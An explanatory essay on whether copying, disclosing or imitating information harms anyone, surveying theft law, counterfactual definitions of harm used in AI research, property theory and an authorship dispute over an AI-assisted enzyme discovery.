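# How AI harm frameworks treat harms that deprive no one of anything

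## What it means to take information that its holder still has

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can copy, reveal and imitate things that belong to or concern particular people without taking those things away. A large language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it, may repeat part of a published book, disclose a fact about a private individual, or write in the style of a known author. The author still has the book and the style, and the individual still has the information. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such acts harm anyone. This matters in practice because the companies that build these models train them to avoid causing harm, and someone has to decide what counts as harm.

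Three cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a reader asks a model for a chapter of a copyrighted novel, and the model reproduces it word for word. The reader was only curious and would never have bought the book. In the second, a stranger asks a model about a named woman, and the answer includes an illness she had mentioned only to her doctor and family. The stranger does nothing with the information, and she never hears of it. In the third, a user asks for new stories in the style of a living author, and the model writes them. None of the sentences come from the author's books, but anyone who knows the books would recognise the voice.

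The printed chapter is a *reproduction*, output that repeats a protected work in whole or in substantial part. The disclosed illness is an *exposure*, output that reveals a fact the woman had reason to expect would stay restricted. The stories are an *imitation*, new material that resembles someone's style, voice or face without repeating a particular work. None of these seems to involve *deprivation*, which is taking from someone a thing they had or would have had, or the use of it.

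Real cases usually involve some loss as well. Some readers who get a free chapter will not buy the book they would otherwise have bought, and an employer who learns of an illness may withdraw a job offer. The first two cases leave out such losses on purpose, since hardly anyone denies that a lost sale or a lost job is a harm. The third case is less clear because new stories might compete with the author's own, and whether they do is a question of fact.

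### Rivalry and excludability

Economists call a good *rivalrous* if one person's use of it interferes with another's. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a Game Boy in its 2024 consultation paper *Digital assets as personal property*. Bob cannot use the Game Boy while Alice is playing Pokémon Red on it. A song is *non-rival*, because Alice and Bob can both sing it at the same time without either having any less of it.

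*Excludability*, a separate property, is the degree to which a holder can keep other people from using a good. Alice can lock the Game Boy in a drawer. To keep a song from others, a songwriter has to either not perform it or rely on a technical barrier, such as a subscription service, or a legal one, such as copyright.

The woman's diagnosis was non-rival from the start, since her doctor's knowledge of it never reduced her own. She had the power to exclude others from knowing it, and the model's answer ended her power to exclude one stranger. Price and copyright made the novel partly excludable. A style is barely excludable once the books are on sale, because any attentive reader can learn it.

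The best-known statement of non-rivalry is more than two centuries old. In August 1813 Thomas Jefferson, the former US president, answered a query about Oliver Evans's patent on machinery for moving grain. A person can possess an idea exclusively only while keeping it private, wrote Jefferson, in *To Isaac McPherson Monticello, August 13, 1813*. Once the idea is out everyone has the whole of it, and nobody has less: "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me." (A taper is a thin candle.)

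Jefferson used the candle to argue that inventors have no natural right of property in their inventions, but he allowed that a society may give them an exclusive right to the profits if it wants to encourage useful ideas. On this account, non-rivalry means the right isn't needed to protect the inventor's own use, but encouraging useful ideas is still a reason to grant it.

The end of the letter is also a little at odds with the candle comparison. Jefferson asked his correspondent, Isaac McPherson, as a point of honour, to make no use of the letter that might cause him trouble. Jefferson still had his opinions after sharing them, but he cared what happened to them. Stern (2024), in *Intellectual Property and the Myth of Nonrivalry*, argues that the standard account overlooks this sort of conflict.

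Digital things can be rivalrous, just as physical things can. The Law Commission regards crypto-tokens such as bitcoin as rivalrous and ordinary digital files as non-rivalrous. It gives this as a reason why the tokens can be property while the files, as currently designed, cannot. In its view, one of property law's main functions is to allocate rivalrous objects between people who cannot all use them at once. If that is right, a person who copies a file has interfered with something that property law was not designed to allocate.

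### Theft and the intention to deprive

The law of theft makes the link between wrongdoing and deprivation most explicit. Under section 1 of the UK's *Theft Act 1968*, which still governs theft in England and Wales, a thief is someone who "dishonestly appropriates property belonging to another with the intention of permanently depriving" the other person of it. The taker need not gain anything. Borrowing is not theft unless its length and circumstances make it equivalent to an outright taking, as when someone borrows a season ticket and returns it after the last match.

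Two details of the Act suggest that a taking can be wrong without causing a loss, even when the goods are physical and rivalrous. First, theft requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently, but the deprivation need not happen. A shoplifter whom a guard stops at the door has already committed theft, even though the shop gets everything back. Second, Parliament created separate offences for some takings that the main definition would have missed. A person who drives off in someone else's car without consent is guilty under section 12 even if they mean to return it, and section 11 covers the removal of exhibits from galleries and similar places open to the public. The maximum sentences in the original Act were three years for the car and five for the exhibit, against ten for theft.

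In the 1970s, a student at Liverpool University got hold of a draft of his upcoming civil engineering exam. He read the questions but never meant to keep the paper, so prosecutors could not easily charge him with stealing it. They charged him instead with stealing "intangible property", which section 4 of the Theft Act 1968 expressly includes. A magistrate dismissed the case, and the High Court agreed in *Oxford v Moss* (decided in 1978, reported in 1979). The judges held that information is not property for the purposes of theft, and that the confidentiality of the questions was a right *over* property, not a right *in* it.

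The judges ruled that what the student had done was not a crime, but they did not approve of it. A layman would call it cheating, and one judge said that "by any standards it was conduct to be condemned," according to *Exam. 'preview' not criminal* (1978), a report of the ruling in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper.

Later commentators have thought that the case could have been decided on deprivation instead. One account in The Independent describes the student's lack of any intention to deprive the owner permanently as "probably a better reason" for the prosecution's failure. Managing IP's *Keeping secrets* makes a similar point but adds that the owner still had the information "although in a devalued form". An exam no longer tests a candidate who has already read it, so the university still had its questions but had lost part of their use. A holder can therefore lose something when information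 is copied, even while keeping the information, if its value depended on other people not having it. That reasoning does not obviously apply to the woman with the illness, because her privacy served no further purpose that the stranger's knowledge spoiled.

American judges faced the same difficulty in a case about bootleg records. From about 1976, Paul Dowling, a collector of Elvis Presley recordings, and a partner pressed and sold records of unreleased Presley performances taken from studio outtakes, film soundtracks and concert tapes. They paid nothing to the owners of the songs' copyrights. They sold enough records that Dowling spent $1,000 a week on postage. Prosecutors charged him with copyright infringement and with moving stolen goods across state lines, a federal crime that covers goods worth $5,000 or more that the sender knows to have been "stolen, converted or taken by fraud".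 They argued that the unlicensed songs on the records made the records stolen, though they did not allege that he had stolen the vinyl.

The US Supreme Court rejected that theory by six votes to three in *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that the statute required the goods to have been physically taken before they were shipped, and that infringement is a different kind of act. An infringer violates rights that the law reserves to the copyright holder, but does not take physical control of the copyright, "nor does he wholly deprive its owner of its use." Blackmun also noted that the government's lawyers had conceded that their theory would allow them to prosecute a magazine for shipping copies of an issue that unlawfully quoted about 300 words from a former president's memoirs.

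*Dowling* is weaker support for the idea that copying is harmless than the quotation suggests. The majority refused to punish copying as if it were theft, but it was interpreting a single criminal statute, and courts have long read such statutes narrowly. The word "wholly" also leaves room for partial deprivation. Nobody disputed that Dowling had infringed the copyrights, and he did not appeal against his nine convictions for doing so. Congress had already dealt with record piracy directly, and in 1982 it had raised the maximum sentence for large-scale copying to five years.

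English judges returned to the question in 2026, in a prosecution over the "gold pieces" that players earn or buy in the online game Old School Runescape. The UK Supreme Court's case summary, *R v Lakeman* (2026), identifies the defendant as a content developer at the game's publisher. *If Runescape gold is property*, a post on the law blog TechnoLlama, recounts that the trial judge had ruled the gold was not property because the supply was infinite, one player's wealth took nothing from another's, and the pieces resembled the pure information in *Oxford v Moss*. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal. In *From loot to litigation*, the law firm Wiggin takes that refusal to settle the matter.

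According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the appeal judges held that rivalry does not decide what counts as property under the Theft Act. They found the gold rivalrous in any case, since a player whose gold someone else transfers away no longer has it. The judges left the older rule about information in place. Esports Legal News reads this rule as covering knowledge that people can share without depriving the original holder of its use, and says that keeping such knowledge confidential does not make it something a thief can steal. A printed chapter, a disclosed illness and an imitated style all look much more like the exam questions than like the gold.

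### Harm, wrong and offence

Stealing a bicycle leaves the owner worse off and also violates the owner's rights, so we rarely need to distinguish the two in ordinary theft. To *harm* someone is to make them worse off or set back their interests. To *wrong* someone is to treat them in a way they have a claim against, whether or not it leaves them worse off. To *offend* someone, in the philosophical rather than the criminal-law sense, is to cause them disgust, embarrassment or a similar unpleasant state of mind.

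A baker who opens a better shop across the road may ruin the old one, which harms its owner without wronging them. Whether someone can be wronged without being harmed is more contentious. Someone who reads a friend's diary and puts it back unnoticed has arguably wronged the friend, and philosophers who think this leaves the friend no worse off call it a *harmless wrong*. Offence is little help with the harder cases, since it depends on the person finding out. The novelist might be indignant about the printed chapter and the author might dislike the imitations, but the woman with the illness is not offended because she does not know what happened.

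### Why the definition matters for training

A *model specification* is a public document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A *risk taxonomy* is a published scheme that sorts the harms or risks of AI into categories. Academics, companies and public bodies have all written them.

Developers' methods differ, but such a document often shapes a model's behaviour roughly as follows. Staff, or another model, write requests that fall under a particular rule or category, and the model in training answers them. Human raters or a grading model score the answers against the written rule, and training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Testers may later use the same categories to look for failures before release. If an act falls under no rule or category, few people will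 write requests about it or score the answers, and the model's behaviour there depends on what it has learned from similar cases.

Suppose a grader judges each answer by whether it left anyone worse off. The printed chapter passes, because the reader gained something and the novelist lost no sale. The disclosed illness also passes if the grader knows that nothing came of it, though no model could have known that when it answered. The stories pass unless someone can show that the author lost readers because of them.

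So narrow a test has some merit. A model that refused whenever somebody might object would be of little use to a biographer or a parodist. A developer can also forbid an act under a heading such as copyright or privacy without first deciding whether it is harmful. But when the instruction is only to avoid harm, what it covers depends on what "harm" means. If harm means loss, the chapter, the illness and the borrowed style may fall outside what developers train their models to avoid.

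## The view that harm requires a loss

The standard philosophical version of the idea that harm is loss is the *counterfactual account of harm*, which holds that an act harms a person if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. To apply it, we compare what happened with the *baseline*, which is what would have happened without the act. Lawyers make a similar comparison when they use the *but-for test* to determine whether the loss would have occurred but for the act.

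A grader who asks only whether an answer left anyone worse off is applying the view that harm requires a loss. That is why the printed chapter and the undiscovered disclosure both passed.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) call this the most widely accepted definition of harm. Its well-known critics include the philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Bradley thought that the counterexamples to it looked fatal and that philosophers should replace the notion of harm altogether. Both groups tried to rescue the idea by stating it mathematically, so that AI systems could use it.

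### Gordon's argument for harmless copying

Wendy Gordon, a copyright scholar, applied the account to copying in *Harmless Use* (2009), which proposed that copyright owners should usually be unable to sue over copying that does them no substantial harm. She measures harm against what would have happened if the other person had not acted. Giving away a thousand copies of a book harms the author if the recipients would otherwise have bought it, because the author loses that income, but the author loses no sales if none of them would have bought it.

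Gordon compared harmless copying to gleaning. Leviticus tells farmers to leave the grain at the edges of their fields for the poor and for strangers, and the farmers still keep the main harvest. She also argued on economic grounds that, because lawsuits are expensive, it is cheapest to leave a benefit with whoever happens to receive it, and that people who may use what they find are more likely to make something new from it. She objected that record companies could collect thousands of dollars from teenagers without proving any harm, when people who harmlessly cross someone's land ordinarily owe only a token sum.

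Gordon also did not count dislike as injury. Following John Stuart Mill, she gave no weight to "moralizing interests", such as one person's disapproval of another's drinking. Almost any use of a book will displease someone, and if displeasure counted as injury, authors could forbid criticism and parody. She did count severe insults to dignity as harm, though she found it hard to imagine one in copyright serious enough to justify legal restraint.

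Gordon allowed two exceptions. An owner could sue for a nominal sum to settle who owns the work. An owner could also claim a share of the profits from a deliberate commercial use, if the user was already arranging licences before production and would still be better off after paying. For example, a film company that adapts a novel would owe the novelist a share of its profits even if the novel lost no sales. Gordon found a precedent in a 1936 Kentucky case, in which a man who ran tours of a cave partly under his neighbour's land had to share the proceeds.

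The second exception may apply to AI developers. A curious reader who asks a model for a chapter resembles the gleaner, but a profitable company that sells access to the model and already pays to license other books looks more like the film company. So Gordon's argument may excuse the reader without excusing the developer. The developer would then owe money for a use that Gordon calls harmless, so even her scheme does not make harm the only ground for liability.

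### A formula for expected harm

The counterfactual account is also attractive because investigators can try to measure a loss. Richens and colleagues begin with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because no one who would have lived without it dies after taking it.

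Survival rates alone cannot capture that preference. Richens and colleagues therefore define harm as follows:

> expected harm = average of max(0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*))

Here *a* is the action the agent took, and *ā* is the *default action*, which is the baseline. The variable *x* stands for circumstances that the action cannot affect, such as the patient's medical history. The actual outcome is *y*, and *y′* is the outcome that would have followed the default action. *U* is a number that represents how well off the person is.

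The term max(0, …) equals the difference when the person would have done better under the default and zero otherwise, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss. The average covers every combination of actual and alternative outcomes, each weighted by its probability under a *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes.

Let *U* be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not, and let the default be no treatment. Treatment 1 then has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because it kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated.

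If we swap the two *U* terms, the formula measures expected benefit. Benefit minus harm equals the difference in average welfare between the action and the default, so an agent that only maximises average welfare will accept any amount of harm for an equal benefit. To make an agent more careful, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from its objective, where λ sets how averse to harm the agent should be. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, built from trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the benefit by only 2%.

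They also prove a result about agents that maximise a score based only on what happened, not on what would have happened otherwise. Under mild conditions, there is always some change in the environment after which such an agent will choose needlessly harmful actions, even if it can retrain in the changed environment. This matters for training because scores learned from human feedback are usually based only on what happened.

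Harm is harder to measure than it looks from the formula, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The figure of 0.1 depends on assuming that patients allergic to Treatment 2 are as likely as others to recover on their own. The survival rates alone, 50% without treatment and 80% with it, are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients being harmed.

An author's losses are easier to estimate in this respect. Suppose 200 people would buy a book if no free copy were available, and 150 buy it when one is. We can't tell how many of the 150 are among the 200, but all the royalties go to the same author, who has lost 50 sales overall. A fair comparison of total sales is therefore enough to estimate the loss, though it may be hard to find one.

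Other researchers have since put the definition to work:

- Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an outsider can learn about how much harm an AI system expects its own decisions to cause. They assume that the system acts on an internal model of the world and predicts the effects of its decisions correctly in the setting where the outsider observes it. Its behaviour then confines the expected harm to a range but does not fix it exactly.
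- *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to systems that learn by trial and error. It separates the proportion of people who do worse under an action that is better on average from the size of their losses.
- *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) uses the but-for test to separate cancers that a clinician found only because of an AI tool from those the clinician would have found unaided.

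Sawant and Stensrud (2025) are more critical in *Counterfactual Harm*, where they use an example with three tuberculosis treatments to show that comparing options two at a time can produce a circular ranking. Treatment B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They would instead rank treatments by expected utility, meaning average welfare, without considering what would have happened to each patient under another treatment. Comparing every treatment with one fixed default also avoids the circularity, but the ranking then depends heavily on the choice of default.

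### Adding a default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a *default utility*, *d*, the level of welfare that the person could reasonably expect. An act harms someone if the person ends up below *d* and doing the act instead of some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They define "caused" using *actual causation*, which is broader than the but-for test. An act caused an outcome if both occurred, the outcome would have been different had the agent acted differently while certain other facts stayed as they actually were, and the cause contains no unnecessary parts. If we hold no other facts fixed, this reduces to the but-for test.

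Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the yes-or-no definition into an amount:

> harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o′*)) − *u*(*o*))

The actual outcome is *o*, the alternative outcome is *o′*, and *u* gives the person's welfare in each. If there are several alternatives, *o′* is the one that gives the largest harm. The term min(*d*, *u*(*o′*)) takes the lower of the default and the alternative, so nobody is harmed by missing out on something that was neither expected nor possible.

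In one of their examples, Alice's restaurant bill is $100 and the customary tip is $20, but she has only $5 in cash and the restaurant takes only cash tips. If she leaves all $5, she does not harm the waiter. If she leaves $1, the harm is $4. If she has $30 and leaves $20, the harm is zero, although the waiter would have liked the other $10.

The two definitions disagree about the medical treatments. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and set the default at being cured. Under their definition, Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, and Treatment 1 harms the 16% who die after taking it but would have survived on Treatment 2.

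Richens and colleagues object that doctors would call Treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues reply that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats no one causes no harm. Both objections seem right to me, but neither shows that one baseline suits every question.

### Ten thousand free copies

Suppose a model gives a whole book to 10,000 readers. Without the free copy, 2% of them would have bought the book, earning the author a $2 royalty on each sale. The author loses 200 sales, or $400. The other 9,800 copies cost the author nothing.

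In the formula of Richens and colleagues, let *U* be the author's income from one reader, and let the default be that the model refuses. A would-be buyer brings in $2 if the model refuses and nothing if it provides a copy, so the harm is $2. Any other reader brings in nothing either way. When the kind of reader is unknown, the expected harm per copy is 2% of $2, or 4 cents, which comes to $400 for 10,000 copies. The formula of Beckers and colleagues gives the same total if *d* is $2 for each would-be buyer.

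Now suppose that a pirate website would have served the same 200 buyers if the model had refused. The author would have earned nothing from them either way, so by the but-for test the model causes no loss. The website causes none either, because it never supplied the buyers. Yet the author still earns $400 less than if there had been no free source. Philosophers call this *preemption*, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

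In a variant called *overdetermination*, the model and the website both supply every buyer at the same moment. Without either one, the other would still prevent the sale. Neither source causes a loss by the but-for test, again, although together they cost the author $400.

The basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero for each source in both situations. They also offer a *path-specific* version, which leaves out some of the ways an action affects the outcome. In the preemption case, we can keep the website idle, as it actually was, even though a refusal would have sent buyers there. If the model had refused, the 200 readers would then have bought the book, so the harm is $400. Beckers and colleagues reach the same figure by keeping the website idle.

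Holding the website fixed does not help with overdetermination, because in that case the website actually supplied the copies. Neither source is an actual cause on its own, but Beckers and colleagues allow a combination of events to be a cause, so the two supplies together cause a loss of $400. The basic formula also gives $400 if we treat both supplies as a single action.

| Situation | Basic formula | Path-specific formula | Actual causation, with *d* = $2 |
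|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model supplies the book | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| The website would have stepped in | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Both supply it at the same moment | $0 for each source | $0 for each source | $0 for each source, $400 for the pair |

Small differences in timing can change the answer. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. In a causal model that records which came first, the heart attack is the cause of death. Similarly, if the AI model's copy reaches a buyer first and the buyer decides not to buy before the website's copy arrives, the AI model is the cause of the lost sale.

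The problem also arises for engineers who investigate accidents involving several AI agents. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping and analysing records of such systems, addresses the risk that someone will spread a harmful act across redundant agents so that each one's but-for share is close to zero. The design uses the same notion of actual causation, and also compares the harm that removing all the agents would prevent with the harm that removing one at a time would prevent. In the case of the two simultaneous sources, removing both would prevent $400 of harm, while removing either one alone would prevent none.

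### Which facts to hold fixed

Both repairs have drawbacks. Beckers and colleagues object that the path-specific formula lets analysts choose whichever causal paths give the answer they want. Richens and colleagues reply that analysts need this freedom, and they defend it with two stories that share the same causal structure.

In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops another thief, Eve, from stealing $2. Most of us would say that Alice harmed Bob. In a second story, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Many people would say that Alice did not harm him. A formula applied the same way to both stories must get one of them wrong, so Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the first story and include it in the second.

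They also argue that defining harm by actual causation counts too many cases as harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not, so the soldier dies whatever the officer does. But the first sniper did not fire, and if we hold that fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition of Beckers and colleagues therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

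Beckers and colleagues have a stricter definition for some cases of this kind. It adds the condition that the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would not have left the person worse off. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a fence and slightly injures its driver, when doing nothing would have led to a much worse crash. The car has harmed the driver, but not strictly, unless it had a third option, such as a warning that would have let the driver avoid both collisions. The officer still meets the added condition, because the soldier's fate was equally bad either way.

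For the book, it seems reasonable to hold the website fixed. A thief cannot excuse a theft by pointing out that someone else was about to commit it, and "they would have found it elsewhere" sounds like a similar excuse. But the excuse may sound weak because the thief had no right to the goods. If so, we are partly using a judgement about who has wronged whom to decide which facts to hold fixed, and loss alone does not settle whether there was harm.

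### What counts as welfare, and compared with what

Neither formula includes money, property or rivalry. *U* can represent anything that matters to a person, including both the action itself and its results. Suppose the author cares about control, and minds each unauthorised copy as much as losing 5 cents. With no pirate website, each would-be buyer's copy now has a harm of $2.05, and each of the other 9,800 copies, which were harmless before, has a harm of 5 cents. The total harm rises from $400 to $900.

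The result for the woman with the illness also depends on how we define welfare. If her welfare is lower whenever a stranger knows her diagnosis, the disclosure is a harm under the formula even though she never learns of it, but if only her experiences affect her welfare, it is not. We can't use the formula to decide which view is right, because we have to decide what makes a life go worse before we can write down *U*.

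This weakens the claim that the counterfactual account keeps dislike from counting as injury. Gordon excluded moral disapproval through her choice of what counts as welfare, and the but-for test alone would not have excluded it. If *U* includes every preference, it includes both the woman's wish for privacy and a novelist's wish that nobody write parodies. Counting the first but not the second requires a further reason.

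The baseline matters just as much. A familiar objection to the counterfactual account concerns omissions, or failures to act. Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. On a simple reading of the account, she has harmed Bob because he would have been better off with the clubs, yet she seems only to have failed to benefit him.

Both groups of researchers answer by choosing a suitable default. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is for Alice to keep her clubs, so she does no harm by keeping them. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him. Beckers and colleagues set Bob's default utility at the level of having no clubs, but raise it if he is a golfer's long-serving caddy who has received a new set every season.

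The answer works, but it relies on what Bob is entitled to or can reasonably expect. With copying, people often disagree about those entitlements and expectations. If the default is that the model refuses, the author's loss is $400. If the default is that the developer pays a licence fee for every copy, the author loses a fee on each of the 10,000 copies. If readers are entitled to free access, a model that refuses harms the readers.

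Both groups accept that their formulas don't determine the default. Richens and colleagues compare the choice to a drug trial, where it makes no sense to ask how effective a treatment is without saying what it is compared with. Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about the default, and that stating it openly at least shows where they disagree. This defends the definitions well, but it is less helpful to someone grading a model's answers under an instruction to avoid harm, since two graders who chose different defaults could both apply the formula correctly and give the same answer opposite scores.

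### One copy and a practice of copying

Consequentialists judge conduct by its results, but they disagree about which results to count. An *act consequentialist* looks at the results of each particular act, and so might seem bound to accept copying that deprives nobody of anything. A *rule consequentialist* asks which rules would have the best results if people generally followed them.

If a reader copies a book they would never have bought, an act consequentialist will normally approve, since the reader gains and the author loses nothing. A rule consequentialist has to consider what would happen if everyone felt free to copy, including people who would otherwise have paid.

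Gordon used this kind of reasoning to explain the US Supreme Court's 1918 decision in *International News Service v. Associated Press*. International News Service could not send its own reports from the war in Europe, so it copied the Associated Press's published stories, and the court ordered it to stop. Gordon said the case was about stopping "a whole crowd from taking the entire field of grain," and she thought local newspapers were the greater danger. If they could copy the news freely, they would stop paying for it, and West Coast papers could even copy stories from that morning's East Coast editions. Perhaps no agency could then afford foreign correspondents.

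She admitted that disaster was not inevitable, because the two agencies might have reached an informal agreement. She also cited the legal scholar Douglas Baird, who argued that the court's order made little difference to what International News Service did. So the case illustrates how copying could destroy its source, but it is weak evidence that this would have happened.

A rule consequentialist does not have to favour a ban on copying. If each of the 9,800 readers who would not have paid gets $1 of enjoyment from the book, they gain $9,800 in total, while the author loses $400. A rule that allowed the copying would then produce more total benefit than a ban, unless the lost income stopped authors from writing books that readers would have valued more.

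Act and rule consequentialists are closer to agreement about an AI developer than about a single reader. A model usually cannot tell which of the people asking would have bought the book, so a developer that allows it to answer one of them allows it to answer them all. The act to evaluate is then the developer's decision, which costs the author $400. If there are several developers, the two views diverge again. Each developer can argue that its own decision changed nothing because readers would have got the book from another model, but a rule consequentialist will consider what the developers do together.

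How we add up small harms also matters. Beckers and colleagues point out that a simple total ignores who bears the loss, and they suggest a penalty when it falls disproportionately on a group identified in advance, which could be a single person. This would give more weight to the loss of the book's author, who bears the whole $400 while thousands benefit. They also discuss weighting probabilities to reflect how people react to small risks, which sometimes means treating them as zero. That would be a mistake with the book, because if we rounded each reader's 2% chance of being a buyer down to zero, every copy would look harmless even though the author would still lose $400.

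## The view that losing control of information is a loss

Under the counterfactual account, disclosing the woman's illness is a harm only if we have already decided that a stranger's knowing about it makes her life go worse. The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a way to decide this in *Harm to Others* (1984), a book on what conduct the criminal law may forbid. He defined harm as a setback to a person's *interests*. You have an interest in something when you have a stake in it, meaning you gain if it goes well and lose if it goes badly.

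Feinberg's notion of an interest covers more than property but not everything a person wants. It includes what nearly everyone needs before they can pursue any plans, such as health and a minimum income, as well as a person's larger aims, such as writing good novels or raising a family. A passing wish does not create an interest, because an aim has to be fairly lasting and bound up with the person's other plans. An interest can be set back without the person knowing. If someone spreads a libel about Feinberg among people whose good opinion he values, his interest in his reputation suffers even if he never hears of it.

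People can have an interest of this kind in deciding who uses their work, facts about them or their likeness. A novelist who has spent ten years on a set of characters has a stake in what other people do with them. The woman has arranged part of her life around who knows about her illness. Both may therefore lose something when the model answers, even though they keep everything they had. The definition allows for such an interest but doesn't show that everyone has it, since another novelist might not mind.

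### Rivalry as a conflict of desires

Stern reaches a similar position from property law. On the standard account, people can share a song without using it up, so there is no conflict for property law to settle. Stern thinks this conclusion does not follow.

Stern begins with an apple that Arnold and Betty both want to eat. They need a rule because they cannot both get what they want. Whether wishes conflict depends on the people as well as the object. Three friends can share a four-seat car if they are all going to the same place, but not if they want to go in opposite directions. Stern concludes that, for the purposes of property law, a good is rivalrous to the extent that people have incompatible desires about what happens to it.

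He also points out that one of the parties may not want to use the thing at all. Suppose Walt wants to build a theme park on a piece of land, and Teddy wants the land to stay as it is, though he has no plans to walk there or even look at it. Property law regularly deals with conflicts like this.

The same can happen with information. In 2015 lawyers for the singer Steven Tyler demanded that Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, stop playing "Dream On" at his rallies. Adele, Neil Young and R.E.M. also complained about his use of their music. R.E.M. could still play its own songs, but it did not want the campaign to play them. By Stern's definition, the songs were rival between the band and the campaign, even though any number of fans could still sing them at home.

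Stern does not claim that the musicians should win. He also accepts that some people will prefer to keep the word "rivalry" for things that get used up, as long as they stop concluding that, because information is non-rival, nobody has a reason to object to its use.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nothing is at stake when information spreads. It less clearly shows that one side in particular suffers a loss. If the band gets its way, the campaign loses a song it wanted to play. Someone's desire goes unmet either way, so we need a further reason, such as Feinberg's idea of a stake, to say that the band is the one harmed.

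One possibility is to ask whose desire is stronger. The novelist J. D. Salinger sued to stop a publisher from printing his letters. Stern suggests that if readers had valued the letters more than Salinger valued his privacy, a publisher could have offered him enough money to agree. His refusal is some evidence that he cared more. But people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. If publishers had started with the right to print the letters, Salinger might not have been able to afford to buy it from them, and the same test would have favoured the readers.

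### Privacy and copied files

Stern's account seems most natural for privacy. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Supreme Court defines a seizure of property as a "meaningful interference" with someone's possession of it. Some lower courts have concluded that police who copy a computer's files seize nothing, because the owner still has them.

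Stern replies that a right to possess something normally includes a right to stop other people possessing it. Officers who copy a set of documents invade their owner's privacy about as much as officers who take the filing cabinet. He also imagines someone who has forgotten what they wrote in a two-year-old email. They might not care about losing the email for good, but care a great deal if somebody else read it.

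Similarly, the woman wants the stranger not to know about her illness, and the model's answer defeats that desire whether or not she finds out. But a conflict of desires does not show that her life goes worse. Nor does protecting privacy require Stern's definition. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, for example, has argued that copying data should generally count as a seizure, while accepting that data is non-rival.

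### Rival things attached to information

A more cautious version of the view holds that copying leaves the information intact but may use up something attached to it, such as its secrecy. The loss is then of that thing rather than of control itself. Stern observes that when someone reveals a secret, we can say either that the secret is gone or that the information is unchanged and one more person has it. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the first includes what the holder cared about.

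*Secrecy* shrinks with each person who learns the information, and the holder usually can't restore it. The university in *Oxford v Moss* lost secrecy when the student read its exam. *Exclusivity*, being the only one able to use or supply something, can survive publication. Anyone may read the patent on a new drug, but only the patent holder may sell the drug or license others to do so. *Being first* belongs to one person or team unless there is a tie. *Credit* is easier to divide, because a later author can acknowledge an earlier one. If credit goes to the wrong person, a correction can restore it to the right one. *Attention* is rival because readers have limited time. Someone who spends an evening reading an imitation of a novelist might otherwise have read the novelist's own books, or might only have watched television.

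A supporter of the counterfactual account can count all these losses without agreeing with Stern about desires. But the cautious version leaves out some cases that his account includes. When the US government has forced companies to hand over confidential information, courts have held that the government owed them nothing as long as it kept the information from competitors and the public. The companies kept the commercial advantage of secrecy. Stern objects that a company may have wanted to keep the information from the government itself, and it completely lost the ability to do that.

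### The dispute over an enzyme system

Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, that Claude had made a discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 copies of the model, working as agents, searched a DNA database for 21 hours. In viruses that infect bacteria, they found a long series of evenly spaced repeats next to a known enzyme. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

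The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and kept drafts of his dissertation in a private Claude account. Martínez Ron (2026) reports in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* that Rodríguez Mestre says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. His work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet compare the two findings.

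Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, September 2026). Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway (*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, 2026, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review).

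He did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and he said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

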